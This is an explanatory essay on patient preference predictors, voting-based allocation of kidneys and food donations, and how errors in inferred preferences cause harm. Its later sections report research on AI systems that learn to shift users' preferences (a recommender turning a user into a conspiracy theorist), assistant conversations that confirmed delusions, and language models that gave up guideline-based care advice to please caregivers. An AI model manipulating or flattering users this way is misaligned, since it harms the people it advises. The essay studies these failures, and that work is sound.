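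She proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. A clinician types a question, and the program searches the patient's messages, emails and posts for relevant passages. It quotes them word for word, with the date, source and a link, sorted into those for and against the treatment. It makes no prediction, so the family and doctors have to weigh the passages themselves.

This is an improvement when the patient has said something clear, but sorting passages also takes judgement. Marchegiani's own sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and an email saying her faith is important to her as a sign that she may have wanted it. Registering as a donor concerns what happens after death, and many religious people refuse life support. A program that sorts evidence this way relies on generalisations about other people,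 which is what Marchegiani objects to in the P4. The family can at least see the passages and disagree.

The dilemma also leaves out evidence that becomes relevant only when combined. The woman with the chronic illness made two earlier choices about time in hospital, and neither record covers the new 90-day treatment. A retriever could show her family both records, but they would still have to work out what the choices imply about the treatment. They might manage that alone with two records but would need help with two hundred. An explicit utility function would do the calculation and let them check it, which a fine-tuned language model can't do as reliably.

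In reply to a similar complaint, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. It might cite an email in which the patient described a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke, and said that she would never want to live like that. Her family could then judge how much the email matters. However, a language model can invent a plausible email, or cite a real one that had no effect on its prediction. The reasons would be more useful if the program had to link each one to the original text, as the retriever does. A system could show both a prediction and the relevant passages, with a warning when there are none.

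Privacy is a harder problem for the retriever than for a P4. When searching for Alice's views on life support, it might show her parents messages she had hidden from them about her loss of faith or an affair. It would also expose what her friends wrote to her in confidence. Marchegiani accepts that a P4 carries less of this risk because it doesn't quote, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could read the passages first. Earp and colleagues' preferred safeguard is to ask people in advance which data they would allow. This is sensible for both systems, but most people never do this kind of planning.

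Annoni, another critic of the P4, argues that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting her decisions, and an attitude inferred from her emails isn't a decision, however accurate the inference. Marchegiani grants that he might object to her retriever for the same reason, but replies that some messages do record a decision, for example if a patient concludes after a long exchange with a friend that she wants to donate her organs. That reply works only for the clearest cases. If Annoni is right, even a perfect predictor wouldn't respect a patient's autonomy. It could at best ensure that she gets what she would have wanted, though that would still be a considerable benefit.

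### The case for building one anyway

Earp and colleagues answer many of these objections by comparing the P4 with current practice. One critic wanted certainty that a decision would match the patient's wishes, but no relative or doctor can offer that. Others found language models too sensitive to the wording of a question, but wording also affects people's answers. For patients with no relatives, even an imperfect prediction might be the only personal evidence available. A P4 could also draw on a father's messages from last week, even if his estranged son hasn't spoken to him for years.

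They argue that a P4 no more accurate than surrogates could still be worth having if it were quicker or eased some of the strain on families. That seems reasonable, but the relief might depend on families believing that the P4 is more accurate than it is. A daughter who switches off her father's ventilator because a program was "based on him" may be less comforted when she learns that the program was about as accurate as she would have been.

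Their strongest hope is much higher accuracy. They cite Park and colleagues' interview-based agents and write that "something like 85% accuracy" would far exceed most surrogates. But that figure can't be compared with the 68% for surrogates, because only the 85% was adjusted for how consistently people repeat their own answers. Marchegiani adds that those agents were given the interview in their prompts, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on its data, so success with one method is weak evidence that the other would work.

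Another objection is that the money would do more good if spent on advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write them. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes patients more likely to get the care they want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues instead that digital tools should help people state their wishes while they still can.

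Ballantyne and Style, two of the critics, made a proposal that would serve both aims: a P4 would draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct and sign. She could find and fix its mistakes while she was still able to, and the directive would be her own decision, which should satisfy Annoni. The proposal would not help patients who never sign a directive. It might also mislead those who do, if they approve a fluent description of themselves without thinking through what it would mean in a hospital.

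### Who should decide?

People who have made these decisions mostly welcome help but don't want to hand the decisions over. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on substituted judgement. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minorities.

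The interviews covered only 26 people from four hospitals, so they can't show how common these views are. But other evidence suggests many surrogates don't aim at substituted judgement. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, in which 78% focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A better prediction would not change the decision of a son who already knows his father wanted to refuse treatment but can't bring himself to allow it.

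Patients may see this differently. According to the interview study, earlier research found strong support for predictors among patients. If a patient would rather trust a program than her son, substituted judgement seems to require following that preference too. Under Shalowitz and colleagues' suggestion, people could state on an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or a predictor to decide. But most people don't complete one, so hospitals would still need a default.

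Earp and colleagues describe a study in which many German anaesthetists and internists were reluctant to use such tools because they could not see how the tools reached their conclusions and feared that patients would lose their individuality. The doctors also expected some benefits, including less bias and time saved. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be optional, with doctors and relatives remaining responsible for the decision. Other critics doubt that relatives would feel free to disagree. For example, a wife who believes her husband would have wanted a ventilator may feel that she has to prove it if the P4 predicts he would have refused.

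*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (Sim and Choo, 2026) reports that people who tried early prototypes for advance care planning wondered whether such a system would make "their decision or the right decision". Sim and Choo think a system with clear limits could ease a surrogate's burden. But if nobody has settled how much authority the system has, it could become unclear who is responsible when a patient dies.

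No published trial appears to have used a predictor to guide the treatment of real incapacitated patients in a hospital. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4, and NUS Medicine still describes its system as a proof of concept. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that the main obstacle to clinical use is the design of existing models, which ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. Its example is severe brain injury, where doctors and families may have to act quickly. A program that needs weeks to collect a patient's emails and get permission to use them would be of little help in such an emergency.

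## What changes when the decision affects other people?

If two patients need a kidney and a hospital has only one, a perfect patient preference predictor could establish that both would accept it, but not who should get it. Each patient's preferences concern their own life, and here they conflict, so someone else has to weigh one person's benefit against the other's loss. If a program learns to do this from human choices, someone has to decide whose choices it learns from and how it combines them when people disagree. It is also unclear whether one person's preferences about a stranger's life should count at all. These questions hardly matter when a program helps one person with her own treatment.

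*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that when people give differing feedback, AI researchers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

### Turning a survey into priorities

Suppose a woman wants to give a kidney to her husband, but their blood types are incompatible. In a kidney exchange, they can trade with another couple in the same position, so that each donor gives to the other donor's partner. Algorithms in several countries search for a set of trades that helps as many patients as possible, and there is often more than one. For example, a patient with blood type A may have a donor with type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. Only one of the two type B patients can trade, and the standard algorithm picks between them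 arbitrarily.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a survey to break such ties. The researchers first asked 100 people which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. Eighty answers said that age ought to count and ten said that it ought not to, though the researchers had mentioned age as an example. Next were health habits such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9), well ahead of having dependents (18 to 5). The researchers kept the top three characteristics and gave each two possible values, which made eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people then said who should get the kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs.

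To combine the answers, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each kind of patient *i* a score *pᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* chosen over *j*) = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

This is softmax choice between two options, with *p* standing for exp(α × utility). The estimated scores were:

| Age | Alcoholic drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One a month | None | 1 |
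| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to the model, a respondent picks the first patient over the second 81% of the time (1/1.236). When a program observes one person, softmax choice describes how often that person makes mistakes. Here it also has to describe disagreement between respondents. The model can't distinguish a minority's considered view from noise, because the scores are the same whether 81 people in 100 always favour the first patient and 19 always favour the second, or all 100 favour the first but choose the second by mistake 19% of the time.

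An algorithm that added up these scores would also save one healthy light drinker aged 30 rather than fourteen aged 70, because 14 × 0.070 is 0.98, which is less than the younger patient's score of 1. The survey's respondents never chose between different numbers of patients, so none of them had endorsed this result. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm therefore first finds the largest number of patients it can match, and uses the scores only to choose among sets of trades that reach this number.

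The researchers compared the new algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard algorithm matched every kind of patient at about this rate, but the new one matched those at the top of the table nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Most of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

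When the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the matches barely changed. The ranking alone was enough here because the researchers had already decided that the number of transplants comes first, but a ranking isn't enough to advise a patient about a risky operation. The researchers presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using these scores on real patients.

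### What the scores leave out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public to explain how they would allocate kidneys. The participants imagined they were on a hospital committee designing the allocation rules, and made three choices between patients who could differ in six ways, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list and number of dependents.

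Many studies of moral judgements use a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Half of the participants reasoned in ways that this model does not capture. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, whereas a linear model gives the second dependent as much weight as the first. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought dialysis became dangerous. Others said that dependents matter only if they are young, so the importance of one feature depended on another.

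One participant put years of life gained first and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients. The first would gain 10 years and has two dependents, the second would gain 13 and has one, and the third would gain 16 and has none. By this rule, the first patient beats the second and the second beats the third, because in both cases the years are close and the number of dependents decides. But the third beats the first, because they differ by six years. Any model that gives each patient a single score must get at least one of these choices wrong.

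Freedman and colleagues avoided some of these problems by scoring each of their eight kinds of patient separately. This wouldn't be practical if patients were described in more detail. For example, six features with five possible values each would make 15,625 kinds of patient and about 122 million pairs.

Even separate scores don't include people's reasons. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants would give heavy drinkers lower priority because these patients might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patients responsible for their illness. Both groups might make the same choices in Freedman and colleagues' survey, but they would disagree about a patient who gave up drinking years ago. The scores can't show how many people are in each group.

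These were only 20 people, and their explanations may not match what led to their choices. Four of them changed their minds about which features mattered while they were talking, which fits the instability that Boerstler and colleagues found in repeated answers. A simple model might still predict most choices well. However, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) reports that models designed around rules like these can also predict kidney choices accurately, while giving more insight into how people decide.

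### Preferences about strangers

Few people would deny that the singer's preference should count when she chooses between her voice and a better chance of surviving cancer of the larynx. A survey respondent who wants heavy drinkers to wait longer, however, has a preference about someone else's life. One argument for counting that preference is that somebody has to set priorities anyway. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees usually do this in an ad hoc and often opaque way, and a survey of the public at least makes the source of the priorities clear.

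People's preferences about decisions that affect others may come from prejudice or self-interest. A 30-year-old may favour younger patients because they have more years to gain, or because she would benefit from the policy herself. Her choices would be the same in either case, so a program would need a normative assumption to decide whether they express a moral view that deserves weight.

Designers can limit prejudice by leaving certain information out. Freedman and colleagues didn't mention race in their patient descriptions, and nearly all of Keswani and colleagues' participants said without prompting that race, gender and religion should not count. But a permitted feature can still introduce bias. One participant worried about using obesity because it can be related to poverty. Counting obesity against patients would then lower the priority of poorer patients throughout the exchange, even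 if no respondent wanted that.

Someone also has to choose which features to exclude. Freedman and colleagues used a survey to do this, but that still leaves open whom to survey and how many objections are enough to exclude a feature. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes a similar point about social choice theory in general, which seems unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

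### Models that vote

A different design keeps a separate model of each person. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) developed this design with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers take surplus food from donors such as shops to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation, often by convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers, so the groups involved had different interests.

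The researchers built 23 models representing the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted a linear utility function to the answers. *WeBuildAI* reports that linear models were more accurate than neural networks and decision trees, so the subtleties that Keswani and colleagues describe may not have mattered much for prediction in this task.

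Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. In a test on new comparisons, the fitted models matched about 83% of participants' answers on average and the written rules about 78%. The participants then decided whether the fitted model or the written rule should vote for them, and ten chose the fitted model. One of the others, a manager at a recipient organisation, chose his written rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the fitted model, because he thought policy should follow principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

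For each donation, every model ranks the available recipients, and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With *m* options, a first place earns *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for last place. The participants thought the charity's staff should have the most influence, and on average they proposed giving staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since three employees shared 46% and six donors shared 11%, one employee's model counted about eight times as much as one donor's.

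The researchers tested the system in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% under the staff's decisions. The median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, but the votes directed more of it to poorer areas. In practice, the results could differ because the design leaves the final choice to an employee, who sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients.

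### Three accurate models and no decision

Combining votes can leave a decision open even if every model is perfectly accurate. Suppose that a hospital has one kidney and three suitable patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Omar | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Paul | 10 | 6 | 3 |

A surgeon, a nurse and a retired teacher have to choose. The surgeon cares only about years of life gained, the nurse about time spent waiting, and the teacher about dependents. Their rankings are therefore:

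- surgeon: Nora, Omar, Paul;
- nurse: Omar, Paul, Nora;
- teacher: Paul, Nora, Omar.

The surgeon and the teacher would rather give the kidney to Nora than to Omar. The surgeon and the nurse prefer Omar to Paul, but the nurse and the teacher prefer Paul to Nora. Whoever gets the kidney, two of the three people choosing would rather have given it to someone else.

If the committee votes on two patients first and then compares the winner with the third, the order decides the result. Paul wins if they start with Nora and Omar, Nora wins if they start with Omar and Paul, and Omar wins if they start with Paul and Nora. The Borda rule produces a tie, with each patient getting 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points. The Bradley-Terry model would also give all three the same score, as if the committee had no view, even though two-thirds of its members agree about every pair.

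Using the strength of each preference would break the tie. Suppose each member's utility rises steadily with the feature they care about, from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first. For their second choice, the surgeon gives Omar 0.5, the nurse gives Paul 0.67 and the teacher gives Nora 0.33. The totals are 1.33 for Nora, 1.5 for Omar and 1.67 for Paul, so Paul gets the kidney.

However, if the surgeon's numbers ran from 0 to 2, Nora would win with 2.33. We can't tell from the surgeon's choices which scale is right, because doubling a utility function doesn't change which option or gamble has the highest expected utility. Giving everyone the same range may be fair, but it is a decision about how much each person should count, and data about what they want can't justify it.

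The same problem affects language models trained on ratings from many people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys proofs that, under some conditions, training methods violate desirable properties for combining preferences.

### Can a fair procedure be enough?

One reply is that a group can make a legitimate decision without finding the one correct way to combine its members' preferences. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it. Voters often accept the winner of an election even if a different voting system would have elected someone else. Similarly, the committee could agree, before seeing any patients, to settle cycles by waiting time. Omar would then get the kidney, and Paul couldn't complain that someone had chosen the rule to deny it to him.

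*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* describes an approach in which people use voting, discussion and civic engagement to agree on principles for AI systems, instead of having the systems continually add up people's views. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss a policy and try to reach agreement. These assemblies would suit people who change their minds when they have to give reasons, as some of the participants did.

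Some evidence suggests that taking part makes people trust the result. All the participants in the food study said that including several groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more and see both as fairer. But one volunteer who called the algorithm fair still trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also couldn't tell whether the others had put as much thought into their models as she had.

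A fair vote can also produce an unfair policy, such as putting everyone who ever drank heavily at the end of the list. Lee and colleagues suggest letting participants choose only among policies that rest on principles everyone could accept. That would protect some patients from a hostile majority, but people would still have to agree on the principles.

The procedural reply is also less convincing when the people most affected have no say. Freedman and colleagues recruited their respondents from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accept that a real exchange would have to involve patients, donors and doctors. Lee and colleagues left out the people who eat the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them, and relied on the staff of recipient organisations to represent them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 papers, found that most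 projects ask people about particular settings of a system but don't let them make the key design decisions. For example, a kidney exchange might ask patients how much age should count without letting them decide whether to consider it at all.

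## How do errors in inferred preferences cause harm?

An error about someone's values doesn't always do much harm. When a program wrongly estimated how much the woman with the chronic illness disliked hospital, she lost the equivalent of about eleven days of life by following its advice. An error of the same size can do far more harm if a system compares thousands of options, leaves out something she cares about, or advises her in a situation unlike those it learned from. A system can also repeat the error with other patients, or change what they want.

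### Choosing the option that scores best

Suppose that ten treatments are all worth exactly 0 to a patient, and that a system estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the system recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average highest value among *n* such estimates:

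(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

Although every treatment is worth 0, the highest-rated of 10 looks worth about 1.5, the highest-rated of 100 about 2.5 and the highest-rated of 10,000 about 3.9. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse.

The patient loses only if she gives up a better treatment for a worse one. Suppose a standard treatment is certain to be worth 1 to her. If the system compares it with one new treatment worth 0, there is a 16% chance that the new one will score above 1. With ten such treatments, there is an 82% chance that at least one will score above 1. With a hundred, this is practically certain, and she would give up the standard treatment for a worthless one that seemed more than twice as good.

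The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated the average disappointment, which is the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true value, for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07, and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.

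Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule. If the treatments' true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, half of the variation between estimates is error, so the system should move each estimate halfway towards the average. If the true values hardly differ, it should move each estimate nearly all the way. The system therefore needs a good idea of how much the true values differ before it can correct its estimates.

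This correction is harder when the errors come from a wrong utility function, because one wrong weight affects every option. Suppose the woman would give up a month of life to avoid ten days in hospital, but the program infers that she would give up a month only to avoid sixteen days. It then overrates a treatment with a 20-day stay by 0.75 months of life, and one with a 200-day stay by 7.5 months. If it searches through thousands of plans for the highest score, it will tend to choose plans with long stays, because it overrates those most.

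Testing the program on new data may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, but designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. Evaluating the program in the standard way still produced a predicted rise in employment of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee matching used similar methods and reported gains of 22% to 75%.

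Bastani and colleagues prove that such a study can show large false gains even when its predictive model is accurate and stable on data it has not seen, and even when researchers train separate models to choose and evaluate the assignments. For example, flexible models move their estimates towards zero where they have little data, and a program that searches for the best assignment can exploit this bias. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that establish real gains from refugee matching without predicting what would have happened under other assignments. The team used past decisions that someone made at random, and compared outcomes where those decisions happened to match the program's. Doctors don't assign patients to surgery or radiation at random outside a trial, so this test will often be unavailable for medical advice.

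If a system only advises, the patient can reject a treatment it overrates. She may even benefit from a system that doesn't share her preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver choosing between three routes. One time in ten, she confuses the best route with the second best. If an app offers her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly, because the app's mistakes differ from hers.

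However, the driver can't choose a route that the app leaves out, and a shortlist of the five highest-scoring treatments out of a hundred will consist mostly of ones the system has overrated. Song and colleagues also assume that people make random errors about their own preferences, an assumption they consider more natural for low-stakes choices. The best defence of such a system is that people are subject to the curse too. A doctor who compares ten treatments by impression will also tend to favour one she overrates, although she can't compare thousands.

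### Leaving something out

When a utility function omits something a person cares about, a system may sacrifice it to get more of what the function includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this must cause harm. One example is a content platform whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, the example caps the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100.

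Suppose the platform starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. None of these can fall below 0. A system given only revenue and quality as objectives starts to increase them. At first this raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 if all four quantities reach 5. But the system continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

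Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimisation settles down, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum. That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. They show that the person will end up arbitrarily badly off under these conditions:

- more of each quantity is better for the person, but uses up limited resources;
- the system's objective increases with every quantity it includes, leaves out at least one, and never changes;
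- the system pursues this objective as far as it can;
- for any level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level;
- at least one omitted quantity can fall low enough.

The fourth condition holds, for example, if each quantity's effects on utility and resource use don't depend on the other quantities, each additional unit always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and further increases add less and less utility for the resources they use. Many things people value are plausibly like this. A patient's second hour of physiotherapy in a day helps less than the first, but takes up just as much time that he could have spent with friends.

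The theorem describes a system that can keep trading one thing for another. If the singer's doctors offer three treatments, the harm from a program that ignores her voice is limited to the difference between the best and worst of them for her, though that may still be terrible. The theorem better fits a system that plans a disabled man's week for years. Each month it might swap another hour with friends for an hour of exercise, and no single change would seem worth objecting to. If the system only advises him, he can stop following its advice once he notices what he has lost.

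Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to leave unchanged every quantity that the objective doesn't mention, so that any gain it measures is real. This works in theory, but a designer who forgot about friends can't easily tell a system to keep time with friends constant. The second is for the person to update the objective regularly, so that it always includes what currently matters most to them. This guarantees an improvement only if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. A planner that adjusts a weekly timetable can work that slowly, but surgery can't, because the patient is unconscious until the operation is over.

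### Low average error and a large loss

A reward function can be accurate on nearly all the choices in someone's record and still lead to disastrous advice. Suppose the record contains 10,000 choices, of which only one involves a serious illness. The program misjudges each everyday outcome by the equivalent of 0.01 months of life and the serious one by 30 months. Its average error is

(9,999 × 0.01 + 30) / 10,000 ≈ 0.013 months.

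This is less than half a day, and the program would probably get an excellent score on a test of similar choices. But if the person must now make a decision about that serious outcome, following the program's advice could leave them up to 30 months worse off. Computer scientists call this loss **regret**, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one available. Unlike average error, regret depends on the outcomes of the present decision rather than on how often each outcome appears in the record.

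Everyday records make this problem likely. For many kinds of estimate, random uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of observations. An estimate based on four medical decisions would then be 50 times as uncertain as one based on 10,000 meals, if the individual choices were equally variable. The program's estimates are therefore least certain for the outcomes where a mistake would do the most harm. A misspecified choice model adds further errors, which more data would not remove.

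Even a tiny error in inferred preferences can matter if a system bases its whole plan on it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal with a large reward. After reaching the final goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward function gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average reward may be to stay there for ever.

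Suppose a man has to save for ten years to afford each visit to his sister abroad, and a visit is worth 100 to him. A program correctly infers this value from his behaviour, but also wrongly assigns a reward of 1 to each month in which he has enough money for the trip. If he travels whenever he can afford to, he gets a reward of 100 about every 120 months, or roughly 0.8 a month. If he never travels and keeps the money, the program calculates that he gets 1 a month. It will therefore advise him never to go, even though the reward it wrongly adds each month is only 1% of the value of a visit. This error is easy to make when inferring preferences from behaviour, because someone who spends years saving can look like someone who enjoys saving.

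A man who only receives this advice would probably ignore it, because he knows why he is saving. The singer may find it harder to recognise bad advice about life without a voice, since she has never experienced it. Years of good advice about films and restaurants might also make her trust the program more than she should. But she would have much the same lack of experience if she decided alone, so the useful comparison is between the program's prediction and her own. The program could improve its prediction with evidence from singers who have had the operation, and could tell her how few of its observations concern illness.

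### Repeating a mistake

Suppose 10,000 incapacitated patients each have a relative who decides for them, and each relative independently has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong treatment. Almost certainly, between 2,800 and 3,200 patients will get the wrong treatment. Now suppose one system decides for all of them, with a 30% chance of containing an error that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of patients who get the wrong treatment is 3,000 in both cases, but with the single system the actual number is either 0 or 10,000.

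When relatives decide differently, doctors can also compare treatments. If everyone gets the same advice, there may be nobody who chose the alternative, which makes the error harder to find. A real system would usually be wrong for only some patients, but these might always be the same kind of patient, such as people who value their independence more than most. Song and colleagues show that the system with the greatest total benefit never varies its shortlist at random, but that in some cases only a system with random variation can leave every type of user better off than choosing alone.

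Failures that are rare for each user can be common overall. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Errors in inferring preferences are a different kind of failure, but they would add up in the same way if a widely used system repeated them.

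Irreversible decisions make such errors harder to correct. If a system advises 500 patients a month, and those who regret an operation typically take two years to realise it, the system will have advised 12,000 patients by the time the first regrets appear. Patients who die or never regain capacity can't report a mistake. Limiting the system to advice reduces the number of people affected only if patients often disregard it. If nine in ten follow a recommendation, nine-tenths of the harm remains.

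The strongest reply is that a shared error needs to be corrected only once. The designers of a system can quickly fix it for all future patients, whereas nobody can retrain 10,000 relatives. They could also limit the harm by starting with a few hundred patients and waiting for the results. This would not protect those first patients, and it works only if someone can observe the outcome.

### Changing what people want

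A system that learns from someone's choices may also influence them. Suppose a patient doesn't mind whether she has her check-ups at home or in hospital, and accepts the system's suggestion of home each time. If the system assumes softmax choice, with α equal to 1 and a difference of one unit in utility, it will count each visit as evidence that she prefers home, even though she was only following its suggestion. After five visits, even odds that she prefers home will have become 148 to 1 (e⁵).

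The influence can go further if a system gains from changing people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but seeing it makes him like them, and he rates each later one +100. His first three ratings add up to +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have roughly this objective.

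Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him believing them, and would draw him back if he began to doubt them. Following someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

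Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including the person's preferences at the end, those they would have developed without the system, and a single "correct" set of preferences. They classify Evans and colleagues' 2015 work on correcting for biases under the last objective. Someone has to choose the correct set, and pursuing it can still change the person's preferences, as happens with Derek. All eight objectives either allowed undesirable influence or were too cautious. The most cautious one permits an action only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing.

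Planning less far ahead would save Bob, but it isn't a general solution. A system that looks only one step ahead may offer misleading headlines because they get clicks today, whereas one that plans further would avoid them because users eventually lose trust. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximises the ratings people give at the time will always try to change those people if it plans far enough ahead and the change permanently allows higher average ratings.

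These incentives are theoretical, but the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied provide some evidence about real users. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and in a validation test more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human rating. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%).

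In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. A system that learned people's preferences from these ratings could therefore learn to give more of the same advice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that people may really want to defer to an assistant. They also usually could not observe what users valued or did afterwards. Some cases did show clear evidence of harm, including those of users who sent personal messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

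Advice can also change to suit the person asking for it. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 450 simulated cases in which someone asked for advice about an elderly parent, a child or an animal. The researchers used clinical guidelines to identify good care and a worse alternative. In some conversations the caregiver asked for the worse alternative, and in others the caregiver had no stated preference. The table shows how often a model that had given appropriate advice in reply to a neutral question gave inappropriate advice within five turns:

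| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

GPT-6 Luna, which judged the answers, rated most of these failures as carrying a moderate or severe risk of harm. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up milk, although it stated its objections.

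In cases about elderly patients, a request for worse care also had about the same effect on the models' answers whether it came from the patient or from an adult child. When a caregiver wanted worse care, only 12.6% of the models' first inappropriate answers included a question about the patient's wishes or a recommendation to check them. A son who can't bear to let his father die could therefore get advice that reflects his own wishes, even though a surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

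The size of the effect is uncertain. Two medical trainees who reviewed a small sample also found more failures when the caregiver wanted worse care, but their judgements put the increase at 17 and 20 percentage points, compared with 47 for GPT-6 Luna's. The simulated caregivers also kept repeating their request, which real ones might not do. The study measured care against clinical guidelines, so it could count a model as failing for respecting an informed patient's decision to accept a medical disadvantage.

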